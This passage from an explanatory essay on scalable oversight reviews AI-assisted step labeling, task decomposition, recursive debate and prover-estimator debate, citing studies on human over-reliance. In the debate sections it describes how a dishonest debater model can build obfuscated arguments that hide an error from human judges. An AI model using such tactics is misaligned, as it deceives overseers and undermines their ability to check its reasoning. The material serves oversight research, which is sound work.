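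Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern with questions from several fields. For the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, which was not significant. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

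Both studies used members of the public. Mathematicians or programmers may defer less to a bad suggestion because they know more about the subject. But the problem extends beyond these experiments. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to give useful help to judges who know that an AI system is usually, but not always, right.

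Deferring to an assistant can make a set of labels worse even when it makes each annotator more accurate. In the earlier example, three annotators each mislabel 20% of steps independently, and their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If a developer gives them all an assistant that mislabels 12% of steps, and they always follow it, each annotator's error rate falls to 12%. But the error rate of the vote rises to 12%, because the annotators now all make the same mistakes. They also agree on every step, so comparing their labels no longer reveals those mistakes.

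McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into labels. Annotators can guard against this by labeling a step before they see the assistant's view, which Jain and colleagues list among the measures that can reduce over-reliance.

### Splitting a hard step into parts

Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped to break long tasks into pieces that a person could understand. The same approach could apply to a single hard step. If a proof claims that four remaining cases "follow similarly", an annotator who could not assess the whole claim at once might be able to check each case separately.

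Models could do much of this work, as AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a larger task and passes the parts to that model, and a new model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. Repeating this produces a model that imitates a large tree of people, each of whom handles one small part.

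Someone also has to judge whether the parts together establish the whole, and splitting doesn't necessarily make that easier. If the proof actually had five remaining cases, an annotator could correctly approve all four answers and still accept an invalid proof, because no question about an individual case would reveal that one was missing from the list.

Xu and colleagues tested splitting questions into smaller ones with GPT-5-mini and online participants. The model divided each question into an average of about nine parts, answered them and reported its confidence. Participants answered the parts on which its confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined all the answers into one. The table shows how accuracy changed and how many parts went to participants, where the paper reports this.

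| Type of question | Change in accuracy | Parts sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Long reading passages (QuALITY) | +25 points | 0.5% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points | Not given |
| Facts that require a web search (FACTS Search) | +10 points | 48.6% |
| Deception in conversations and agents' work (three datasets) | 0 points | Not given |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points | Not given |

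The largest gain came where people answered almost none of the parts, so most of it probably came from GPT-5-mini. The search questions are better evidence that splitting helps people contribute. All the figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight datasets, about 15 each.

Splitting a question into smaller ones can leave out what the original question was about, as happened with the deception questions. Participants had to judge whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. For a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini wrote smaller questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the system was deceiving anyone. A better prompt might fix that mistake, but whoever writes the smaller questions has to understand what the original judgment depends on.

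Some expert judgments may not split into parts that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their experiments, that an expert may have good reason to be 90% confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line. For example, a programmer who suspects last night's update more than the disk may be relying on experience with hundreds of earlier faults. Dividing the decision into smaller questions will not give an annotator that experience.

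### Narrowing an argument to one disputed step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* between AI systems in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which one wins. In a recursive debate, the models repeatedly choose a smaller part of the argument to dispute, until they reach a question the judge can answer directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One model writes the change, and a second model, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function line by line. The critic disputes one line, which calls a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the installed version differs from the documented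 one. The judge then only has to check which version is installed, without reading the rest of the program.

A debate that halves the disputed part of an argument each round can narrow a million steps to one in about 20 rounds, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Writing out and checking every step may be impossible because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short for an AI system can become far too long when someone converts it into steps a person can judge.

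Debate could give annotators information about arguments they could never read in full. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes the hope that people will come to understand why an answer is right, with little need to defer to the model. But a debate narrows to the flawed step only if the honest debater can tell which part of the opponent's argument contains the error.

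### Errors that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both judges and debaters, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that such an argument contains an error, because its conclusion is false, but neither knows where the error is.

One example uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick mathematical test can show that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has none and splits this into two claims, one that there are no such factors below some number $X$ and one that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot tell which without finding a factor. If the honest debater picks one at random, the dishonest debater can divide that range again.

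Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust this particular trick. They had more trouble with physics, where honest arguments were also long and a single error could make them fail. One partly written honest argument already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side on an individual claim, and Barnes and Christiano consider that unreasonable to expect.

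Anyone who labels steps can get nearly all of them right and still endorse a false argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is wrong, and nobody can tell which. Each step then has a 99% chance of being correct, and an annotator who marks them all "correct" will be right about 99 of them. A grader that learned these probabilities would give every step 0.99, and it might give the same scores to a sound argument whose steps are equally hard to check. More annotators would not help, because none of them could tell which step is wrong.

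First-error labeling gives annotators no way to mark an argument that they are certain fails when they cannot find the first error. They must either guess where it is or leave the task unfinished, and OpenAI excluded unfinished tasks from PRM800K's training labels.

Critics may have a similar problem. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could pick out its better summaries by scoring them directly, and whether people could do so using the flaws the model described. Direct scoring worked better, and larger models did not clearly narrow the gap. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the models may have had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out. If so, the absence of a critique is weak evidence that a step is sound.

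Barnes and Christiano conclude that, without a way to locate an argument's flaws, people can trust it only if random checks would probably expose them. If one of 100 steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds it 10% of the time. If the argument can fail only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are wrong, the same check finds at least one of them about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano expect many important decisions to depend on arguments too long or too fragile for random checks to work, and they think the problem limits task splitting as well as debate.

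### Estimating the chance of an error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which the honest side does not have to find the error. One model, the *prover*, splits its argument into a few claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the probability is too high or too low. The two models repeat this with the parts of that claim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

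Apart from a factor that increases each round, the prover's reward in the last round is

$$s(z-p)$$

Here $p$ is the estimator's probability, and $z$ is 1 if the human judge finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. The prover sets $s$ to 1 to indicate that $p$ is too low, −1 to indicate that it is too high, and 0 if it has no objection. In earlier rounds, $z$ comes from the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims, so the prover can also earn a reward by exposing inconsistent estimates.

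Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and challenges 0.9 as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The estimator can also report that exactly one claim is false, so it can reject the conclusion without contradicting its own probabilities. The prover therefore no longer gains by hiding an error that neither model can find.

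This protection makes it harder for some honest provers to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that an honest argument is *stable*, which means that small errors about its parts cannot have a large effect on its conclusion. If each part has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means a stable argument. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few faulty studies will not change the conclusion that most studies support it, and $\rho$ is only 4. But a 100-step proof that needs every step can be certain to fail even when each step has just a 1% chance of being the wrong one, which makes $\rho$ 100.

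The method therefore helps least with long mathematical proofs, where researchers most want good step labels. It cannot distinguish a sound but unstable argument from a false one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

An honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim it raises, and the human judgment at the end must be correct. The researchers leave systematic human errors as an open problem, so a blind spot shared by the judges would still affect the result. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims per round, which is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten. The proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that ordinary training would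 find one. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

Even if training succeeds, the method may not produce the step labels a developer wants, because an estimator can defeat an obfuscated argument without anyone learning which step is wrong. Losing gives the prover an incentive to make a clearer argument next time, but an annotator still doesn't know which step to mark as the first error.

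### Debate with human judges

Prover-estimator debate is still a theoretical proposal, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no trials with people. Most recent experiments on other forms of debate use language models as judges, so they don't show whether people would judge the same arguments well. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier work found that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. In several of those studies, for example, judges answered questions about stories they had not read.

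Jain and colleagues tested a simple debate, in which raters saw one version of the assistant's output arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. The debate avoided the over-reliance caused by a single verdict, but it did not make raters more accurate, even when the assistant's own verdict was right. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did significantly better. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the debate. The two sides also had no chance to reply to each other, so they could not narrow their disagreement to a point that the rater could check.
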